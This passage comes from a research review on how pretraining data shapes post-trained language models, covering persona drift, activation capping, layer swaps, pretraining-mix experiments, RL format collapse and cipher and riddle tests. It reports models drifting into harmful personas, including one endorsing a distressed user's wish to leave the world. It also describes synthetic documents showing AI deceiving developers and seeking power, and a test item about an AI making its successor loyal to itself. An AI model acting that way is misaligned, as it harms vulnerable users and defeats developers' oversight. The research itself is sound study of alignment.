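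The researchers conclude that the latest user message affects where the model's next reply falls on the axis more than the model's previous position does. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The word "drift" is therefore somewhat misleading, because it suggests that a model slips a little further with each turn. In one chat, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the Assistant. Several practical questions brought it back, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs. In the simple mixture calculation, by contrast, every odd message would keep adding to the evidence against the Assistant. A troubled exchange can still get steadily worse, because users also respond to the conversation.

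The team opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel at a similar distance. In a longer chat about AI consciousness with a user whose relatives were worried, Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

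To test whether the position on the axis causes such replies, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Activation capping keeps an activation's position along the axis $v$, scaled to length 1, from falling below a minimum $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 5, an activation at position 2 has $3v$ added to it, and one at position 6 stays the same. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, with no loss on four tests of ability. When the team replayed the troubled chats with the same user messages, the capped models recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

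None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones. The results also don't show that the models revert to base-model behavior, because a model far from the Assistant persona still takes turns and replies to the user, but in a different persona. To test for reversion, researchers would have to measure whether the base model predicts these replies better than it predicts the Assistant's usual ones.

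### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

A more specific character seems to be involved in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Galichin and colleagues, found "misaligned persona" features in base models. Fine-tuning on harmful content amplified these features, which may explain why models fine-tuned on insecure code can end up praising Nazis.

The features alone don't explain why the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data misbehaved mainly on code-like prompts. A direct test would be to measure whether the features become active only on those prompts. A toxic character is also the kind of thing people notice when reading through a dictionary of features, and fine-tuning may make other changes that contribute to the misalignment but are harder to describe.

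### Swapping early and late layers

If tuning mainly reuses existing features, it might act in the last layers, turning the base model's finished analysis into an assistant's reply. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another.

The results are in logits, the raw scores that a network gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Adding 1 to the difference between two tokens' logits multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e$, about 2.7. For each prompt, Zhou let the base and tuned models write until they first preferred different tokens. He then split both models at about 60% of their depth, ran all four combinations of early and late layers on the text so far, and measured how much the logit of the tuned model's token exceeded that of the base model's. The table's starting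 values are invented, but the effect of replacing the late layers is the average he found.

| Early layers | Late layers | Lead of the tuned model's token (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2.00 |
| Base | Tuned | −1.24 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.40 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 2.04 |

Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.44 when they followed the tuned model's early layers. These increases multiply probability ratios by about 2 and 11, respectively. If the tuned late layers needed only the base model's early processing, they would have added about the same amount in both cases, so instruction tuning must also change the early layers in ways that the late ones rely on.

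OpenMath2, a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics, did not follow this pattern. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. This is plausibly because the base model's early layers already did most of the necessary analysis.

Zhou fine-tuned two base models to give the same answers in one of four formats, such as JSON. The format requests were written in plain words in one version and as a made-up code such as "DAX" in the other. Learning the code made the tuned models' late layers depend more on their own early layers, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes sense if the base model already understands a request for JSON but has to learn what a new code means. A tuned model may therefore keep more of the base model's processing when pretraining has already taught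 it what the request means.

The figures of 0.76 and 2.44 come only from the first point where two models disagree, so they aren't averages over ordinary text. At later disagreements chosen at random, the dependence on the early layers was 56% as large. The prompts in this comparison had no chat format, so the results may differ with the usual chat template.

### Choosing between the prompt and memory

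When a prompt contains a false statement, a model's output can follow either the prompt or what the model learned in pretraining. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in three pairs of small models. They gave the models a false claim, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in a single sentence or in a longer, coherent passage. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model repeated the false claim.

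| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuned models rejected the bare sentence much more often than their base models did, but nearly all of them accepted the claim when given the passage, much as a base model would. For a base model, repeating the claim is a reasonable prediction, since a document that calls Messi a basketball player will probably go on doing so.

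Whether the model relies on the prompt or on memory depends on a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Some of these heads favour the prompt and others favour memory. Pandere and colleagues compared the most important heads before and after tuning by dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of ten share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The measured overlap was 0.60 to 0.82, far above chance.

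Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered the base models' rate of repeating the false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random late heads had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to change how strongly existing heads act rather than involve new ones. The connections between heads changed more, with an overlap of 0.39 to 0.61. The team could map these connections only for the single sentence, so it is less certain that the passage involves the same ones.

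### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A tuned model can also represent a fact correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models and their tuned versions with the output of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' activations. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Tuning made the answers worse on average.

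Tuning had the opposite effect when the models judged whether statements with a negation were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and tuning fixed this. The results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base models already contained the information. But tuning also changed whether the answers were correct, not only their style.

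A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Laubrock also exchanged activations between models. From the middle layers onward, the effect of tuning appeared at the tokens after the text, where the prompt's question is, and not at the tokens of the text. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the change in authorship judgments arose during instruction fine-tuning, and Laubrock traced it to the weights of early layers by swapping layers. This is further evidence against a filter that acts only in the late layers.

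In a final experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a fine-tuning dataset. The resulting model judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries better than a model trained without those judgments, but its answers on chat messages were reversed. A probe trained on the base model's activations for news texts gave the same reversed answers on the chat messages. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to use a distinction already present in the base model, and the model kept using it on texts where it gave the wrong answers.

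## Experiments that change the pretraining mix

Most of the comparisons so far start from a base model that someone else trained. They can show that a tuned model keeps something from its base, but not which pretraining text it came from. To find out, researchers can pretrain two models on corpora that differ in one respect, give both the same post-training, and compare the results. The models are small because pretraining is expensive. In the largest study below, each 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $35,000 in computing.

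### Mixtures of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, replaced text with numbers, so they knew exactly what the corpus contained. Each training sequence had the form

$$x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_n, f(x_n)$$

with a new function $f$ drawn at random from a known family. The team trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each $f(x)$ from the pairs before it. To do this, the network has to work out the function from the examples, much as a language model has to work out from a few lines what kind of document it is reading.

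In one experiment, half the training sequences came from linear functions that depended on all 20 inputs (dense functions), and half from linear functions that depended on only two of them (sparse functions). After 16 examples of a new function of either kind, the resulting model predicted its outputs about as well as a model trained on that kind alone. Models trained on one kind did badly on the other, although both kinds are linear.

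The team then tested functions that fitted neither family well. When a function depended on about four inputs, the mixture-trained model's predictions lay between those of the sparse-only and dense-only models. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have treated the function as dense, because the examples contained no noise and a function of two inputs can't exactly match one that depends on four. So the mixture formula describes even this simple network only approximately.

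Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another model on straight lines and cosine waves, and it predicted both well. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it still made reasonable predictions if one of them dominated, but when both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and fitted the examples poorly. The model handled waves with fairly rare frequencies but failed on frequencies that were almost absent from its training data. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than 100 of roughly a billion sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

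A model's output may therefore resemble nothing in the corpus when pretraining did not cover the context. It is hard to say how far this applies to language, because the model had only 9.5 million parameters and the team failed to train a version that read its numbers as tokens. Text corpora also contain many documents that mix two kinds of writing, such as memoirs with recipes in them, which may help language models combine what they have learned.

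### Adding text about AI systems

If a model learns from its corpus how characters behave, text about AI systems could affect how it plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of such responses.

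Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on whole corpora by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on this corpus unchanged. For another, they removed documents about AI and documents that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text.

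Other models were trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. In one set of documents the AI behaves well, and in the other it deceives people, seeks power or otherwise acts against its developers' intentions (misaligned behaviour). The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and made up about 1% of the tokens. Some models received them throughout training, some only in midtraining, and some only in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents.

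To measure the effect, the team wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. Every model then went through the same post-training, which consisted of instruction fine-tuning on the Olmo 3 Instruct dataset followed by preference tuning.

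The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models received the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the wording given to the base models.

| Corpus | Base, matching questions | Base, other questions | Post-trained, matching | Post-trained, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
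| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Bad AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Good AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

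Among the base models, adding good examples lowered the share of misaligned answers far more than removing AI text did. Adding documents late in training had the largest effects, although it used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The good examples also helped on questions that had no matching documents, so the models had not merely memorised answers.

The effect of removing AI text is less certain than it looks in the table. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50%. The model trained on the unchanged corpus had the strongest bias toward one position, and its 44.7% may partly reflect that bias. But position bias can't explain scores of 0.9% or 73.5%.

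### What survived post-training

Post-training removed much more of the bad documents' effect than of the good documents' effect. On the matching questions, adding good documents throughout pretraining put the base model 35.5 points below the unchanged one, and 28.6 points of that difference remained after post-training. Adding bad documents at the end put the base model 28.8 points above the unchanged one, and only 6.5 points remained. On the other questions, the remaining difference was 3.8 points, slightly more than the variation between prompt wordings. Without "You are an AI assistant" in the prompt, it was 9.8 points.

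The strangest result is that, after post-training, the model given documents about bad AI throughout training chose the misaligned action much less often than the model trained on the unchanged corpus. Tice and colleagues point to earlier research in which exposure to undesirable text early in training made the behaviour easier for post-training to target. But this model's share of misaligned choices had already fallen early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on more documents about bad AI, and they have no clear explanation for that. Evidently, text in the corpus can influence a tuned model without making it copy the behaviour the text describes.

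The effect of the good documents may have lasted partly because post-training hardly covered the same subject. Its 150,000 safety examples were mostly about users asking for something dangerous or offensive, whereas the test questions were about deception and loss of control. Tice and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why models trained on the good documents became slightly worse after post-training. The test questions therefore had a familiar chat format but unfamiliar content, and the pretraining corpus made a large difference to the answers.

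The models seem to have inherited something quite narrow. In the base models, measures of ordinary personality traits such as extraversion barely changed. The good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. The type of document also mattered. In a variant with AI text removed, the team added public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices. Many of the stories' tokens go to plot and scenery, and the stories also resemble the test much less, which may be the main reason.

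Choosing between two written options, as the test requires, is easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't do the long tasks where misaligned behaviour would matter most. The team trained each version only once, so some differences could come from chance. The model with the unchanged corpus reused a pretraining checkpoint from an earlier project. Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

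### A smaller intervention that wore off

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried a similar method with a different value and got a less lasting result. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked being a helpful AI with compassion for animals. The documents portrayed institutions that considered animal welfare as getting better results, but never told the model to care about animals. The team compared this model with one trained on questions paired with compassionate answers.

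On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the document-trained model scored 77% and the other model scored 40%. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The paper's list of contributions includes the claim that the effect survives conventional fine-tuning, but that is true at most for smaller amounts of it.

The initial comparison was also uneven. The document-trained model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the instruction-tuned model, which learned from about 190,000 because instruction fine-tuning counted the loss only on the short answers. The document-trained model might have done better with that much more data, whatever its format.

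The animal experiment differs from the corpus experiments in that the model had already finished pretraining and the training updated only a small set of added weights. Still, it shows that training on documents doesn't necessarily have a lasting effect. Even for their late additions, Tice and colleagues used about 500 million synthetic tokens, around 100 times as many as the animal experiment, and they trained all the weights. Either difference might explain why their effect survived over two million conversations. Repeating the animal experiment with more documents would help separate the two explanations.

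### Pretraining with labels

Removing bad text also removes whatever a model could learn from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the text and labelled it. Before each sentence they put one of two special tokens, meaning good or bad, according to an automatic score. They then trained on the labelled text with the usual next-token loss. For a sentence $x$, the model learns both parts of the mixture

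$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

An ordinary base model samples from the whole mixture of text it was trained on. With a model trained on labeled text, the developer can put the good token at the start of the prompt and sample from $p(x \mid \text{good})$ alone.

The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In one task, a classifier scored sentences for offensive content. Text from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141, about 13 times the average of 0.0011 for text from the label-trained model. Labels also reduced the amount of personal information in generated text and the number of style errors in Python code. The team tried other alternatives to ordinary pretraining, including filtering, but only labelling had one of the best trade-offs between good behaviour and general ability in all three tasks.

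Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models without the labels and added them only in fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on 1.6 billion tokens, nearly half the size of the pretraining set, reduced offensive text much less than using the labels from the start. They conclude that it is better for a model not to learn a behaviour than to learn it and try to unlearn it later.

This seems to conflict with the success of late additions in the AI-document experiments. One possible reason is that offensive sentences occur in all sorts of documents, so a model learns to write them in many contexts. What an AI would do in a high-stakes dilemma is a much narrower topic, and half a billion tokens on it may be enough to outweigh what the model read before. Even in those experiments, the good documents worked best after post-training when the model had read them throughout pretraining.

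In the label experiment, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so the model may have learned to avoid what the classifier detects rather than everything a reader would find offensive. The AI-document experiments don't have this problem. The label experiment also used models that were tiny by current standards and were never turned into chat assistants.

### Reinforcement learning on a known mix

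Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, so the base model determines which behaviours are available to reward. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, traced this back to the corpus. They pretrained models from scratch on mathematical web pages and code, together with synthetic problems and solutions in three recognisable formats:

- TinyGSM, 12.3 million problems solved in Python by GPT-3.5
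- OpenMathInstruct1, 1.8 million problems solved in code by another model, Mixtral
- OpenMathInstruct2, 14 million problems solved in ordinary language by a Llama model

They then used reinforcement learning on the GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the format, but in nearly every run one format became dominant, usually within the first pass through the problems.

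| Model size | Synthetic problems in the corpus | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | A mix of formats | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Ordinary language least common | Ordinary language |

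The format in which the base model was most accurate usually won, even if another was more common. But with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four, the less accurate format won and overall accuracy fell. In the 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary language won, although it was the rarest format and TinyGSM was more accurate at first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems correctly in words. So neither the most common format nor the most accurate one is sure to win.

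The KL-penalised optimum would keep every format that produces correct answers, so the training process itself must cause one format to replace the rest. A format that happens to earn more reward becomes more common, so it makes up more of the next samples and receives more of the training. Raising the KL penalty tenfold preserved some answers in ordinary language, with about the same accuracy.

Reinforcement learning also amplified details that didn't affect correctness. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM had used two kinds of quotation mark around the comments in its code, and during reinforcement learning it settled on one. But the models also learned more than format. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on harder problems outside the reinforcement learning data.

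*Select and Improve* (2026) gives another reason why one pattern can become dominant, which is that more of the training problems suit it. In a controlled setting, reinforcement learning taught the model to use the reasoning style that worked best for each problem. When the training problems were split 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10 between two types, the share of answers in one style closely matched the share of problems that suited it. GSM8K problems are all fairly similar, which would favour a single format, but this doesn't explain why the less accurate format sometimes became dominant.

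### Changing the odds before reinforcement learning

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly changed how likely base models were to produce an exact film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely, fine-tuned another to make it less likely, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact words. Each table cell gives the probability of producing the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

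| Model | Raised beforehand | Unchanged | Lowered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

A starting probability of 3.5% was as good as 28.8%, while one of 0.3% was nearly useless. This makes sense if we count how often the model would see a reward. With 64 samples per update (an invented number), the chance that at least one contains the quotation is

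$$1 - (1 - p)^{64}$$

which is 90% for $p = 3.5\%$ but only 18% for $p = 0.3\%$. If the quotation never appears, there is no reward and nothing to reinforce.

Partial credit can get around this. When the team rewarded near misses, the unchanged Qwen3 1.7B produced the exact quotation almost 50% of the time. On a hard contest problem, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone, but to 92.2% with credit for intermediate steps. However, the partial credit was specific to this problem, so the reward contained much information about the solution. The copy the team had trained to avoid the answer recovered many of the steps but never gave the answer.

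This study used fine-tuning as a substitute for changing the corpus. Fine-tuning a model to make an output less likely may leave its knowledge of that output intact, while a model whose corpus never contained the output has no such knowledge to recover. The experiment therefore shows how reinforcement learning depends on the base distribution, but not how much text is needed to produce that distribution.

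Clay and colleagues also gave an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 random rewards on just 100 mathematics problems. Its score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from about 65% to 62%, and its score on an instruction-following test from 79% to 77%. With random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Training on the narrow set of prompts left most other behaviour in place, which gives some support to the idea that what a model learned in earlier training lasts longest in contexts that post-training doesn't cover.

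### Larger models and longer post-training

None of the corpus experiments included the kind of post-training that leading developers now use. Tice and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and their instruction fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI that they added throughout the corpus. A developer with a far larger corpus might add a much smaller share of such documents and then train the model for much longer on the Assistant's behaviour.

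Results from the finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 give some reason to doubt that the difference would always last. When Tice and colleagues tested it, it chose the misaligned action on 13.6% of the questions with matching documents and 10.2% of the others. Their best model with the same prompt and an otherwise unfiltered corpus scored 12.4% and 9.6%. Olmo 3 was trained without their documents, but it had about ten times as much pretraining, and reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning they had borrowed. Its corpus probably also contains more chatbot text, so we can't tell whether the corpus or the post-training explains its scores.

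Developers could test this affordably by adding the text late in training. They could take one large model before midtraining, train two copies on mixes that differ only in their text about AI, and compare the copies after each stage of full-scale post-training. If the copies came to behave alike during reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, the behaviour learned from the corpus would be fragile. If they did so only when post-training covered the tested situations, the corpus would still determine what the model does in situations that developers fail to anticipate.

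## Tracing outputs back to the training corpus

Pretraining a model again on a changed corpus is too expensive for most questions, and outsiders can't do it for a commercial model. Researchers can instead search the existing corpus for the parts that explain an output. Some count how often a task, number or fact occurs and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. Others look for the individual documents behind a single answer.

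### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model trained to predict web text should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all probable in such text. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which move each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". Decoding works the same way for every shift.

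The team told the models which shift to use, showed them one worked example, and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site.

| Shift | Typical use | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First example in explanations of ciphers | 82% |
| 2 | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Julius Caesar's cipher | 76% |
| 13 | Hiding spoilers in online forums | 51% |
| All others | Rare | Below 3% |

A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 could also decode a shift of 2. In C4, a public collection of web pages, a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2. But it is also more common than shifts of 1 and 3, which GPT-4 decoded better. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's corpus may have a different mix of documents from C4, since a shift of 13 appears mostly in forum posts, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts about ciphers. Perhaps an explanation of a cipher also teaches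 a model more than an encoded message does, in which case a simple count would be misleading.

GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4. Ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% and 80% of the time, respectively, so sorting backwards isn't difficult in itself.

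### The pull of a probable answer

The same cipher becomes harder when the answer is an unlikely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues replaced words in their news sentences with improbable ones, then shuffled the words to make the sentences more improbable still. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

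$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the encoded letters fit a proposed answer, and the second is how probable that answer is as text. In one test, the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". The encoded words differ by one letter ("bjy" and "bja"). As an invented example, suppose "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their", but the model decodes so unreliably that the letters fit "owl" only ten times better. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of "own". If the letters fit "owl" a million times better, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of "owl".

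This predicts that the less a model knows about decoding a message, the more its answer will consist of generally probable text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers were on average only 3.4 single-letter edits from the correct ones. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other errors came from the prompt. When the correct answer was a sentence about a political decision, GPT-4 wrote about a "decryption", which is a much rarer word in general but likely after instructions about ciphers.

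The probability of the input mattered less. Using a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues expected this, because the model is given the input but has to work out the output.

*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests the same idea with known training data. It trained a small transformer on English text in a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating key, and then tested it on random letters. With fewer than 32 examples in the prompt, the model did much worse on these than on English, and about as well as a simple method based on letter frequencies. With 32 examples, enough to reveal every shift in the key, it was 100% accurate. Knowledge of English therefore helped only while the key was uncertain,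 as Bayes' rule predicts.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis. Without results from the base models, their experiments can't show whether fine-tuning weakened these effects or left them unchanged.

### Retests on newer models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly released reasoning model. The model did much better overall, especially on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

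The effect of a task's rarity was harder to detect, partly because o1 got nearly everything right. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. When the team made the tasks harder, a gap in accuracy reappeared. For example, o1 decoded improbable sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Reasoning training seems to have taught the model to carry out unfamiliar procedures more reliably without removing its preference for probable text.

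*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) similarly found that the reasoning model o4-mini outperformed GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, an alphabet-reversing cipher that the paper describes as rarer in pretraining data than shift ciphers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, did better than o4-mini, so reasoning training isn't the only thing that helps.

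*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o decoded at best 36% of natural-language examples exactly right when the letters were shifted by 12. One of the paper's examples, with a shift of 3, shows the output effect on a small scale. GPT-4o was asked to decode "udnler coptzh", which gives the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe". It explained the method correctly and got the second word right, but it wrote the first as "ranker", a real English word.

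### Why frequency is not proof of cause

In an earlier study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in a public pretraining corpus. They found that models trained on it did arithmetic better when the numbers in a problem were more common in the corpus. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Both studies used models that are now old, and larger models have since learned many more rare facts.

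These correlations fit the idea that repetition in the corpus causes better performance, but common things also differ from rare ones in other ways. Small and round numbers are common and may be easier to calculate with. Famous people appear in many documents, and those documents are more likely to include clear summaries. Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion is common on the web and probably in fine-tuning data too, so researchers can't tell from a count of web pages whether a model learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning. For commercial models, researchers don't have the training corpus, so they have to count in a public one and assume it is similar.

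Good comparisons can rule out some of these alternatives. McCoy and colleagues had models count the items in a list, then compared accuracy on pairs of nearby numbers in which one was at least twice as common as the other. GPT-4 did better on the common numbers. Both groups had the same average size, so size doesn't explain the difference, but numbers such as 30 and 29 may still differ in other ways that the comparison didn't control for.

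*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes measuring such preferences by asking models which shift produced a string of random letters. Since every shift is equally plausible, any consistent preference must come from the model. But if models preferred the common shifts, that would be another correlation, and the preference could still come from fine-tuning.

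Establishing cause requires changing the corpus, as in the experiments on pretraining mixes. Kandpal and colleagues also did this, pretraining a model without the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions. The model's accuracy fell on questions with many relevant documents in the original corpus. For facts, this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that arithmetic or ciphers work the same way.

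### Altered riddles

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is no trick, but a model may still answer that Friday is his horse. GPT-4 made a similar error with "owl" and "own", where it also had to follow a small change in the input rather than a much more familiar text.

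In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They gave nine models each question ten times and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the share of riddles each model completed nearly verbatim and its accuracy on the original and altered versions.

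| Model | Completed nearly verbatim | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
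| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Limited ability alone is a poor explanation for the models' lower accuracy on the altered riddles, because these are easier than the originals. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern to the models, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. The altered mathematics problems that Munjal and colleagues used were harder than the originals, so a fall in accuracy could have reflected the added difficulty. Looking for a trick accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

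The memorisation test supports the corpus explanation more directly. Fascendini and colleagues related each model's recall of each riddle to its accuracy, controlling for overall differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. With that increase, a model with a 50% chance on an altered riddle would fall to 43%. Low ability would hardly explain why a model does worse on the altered version, which is easier, when it remembers the riddle better.

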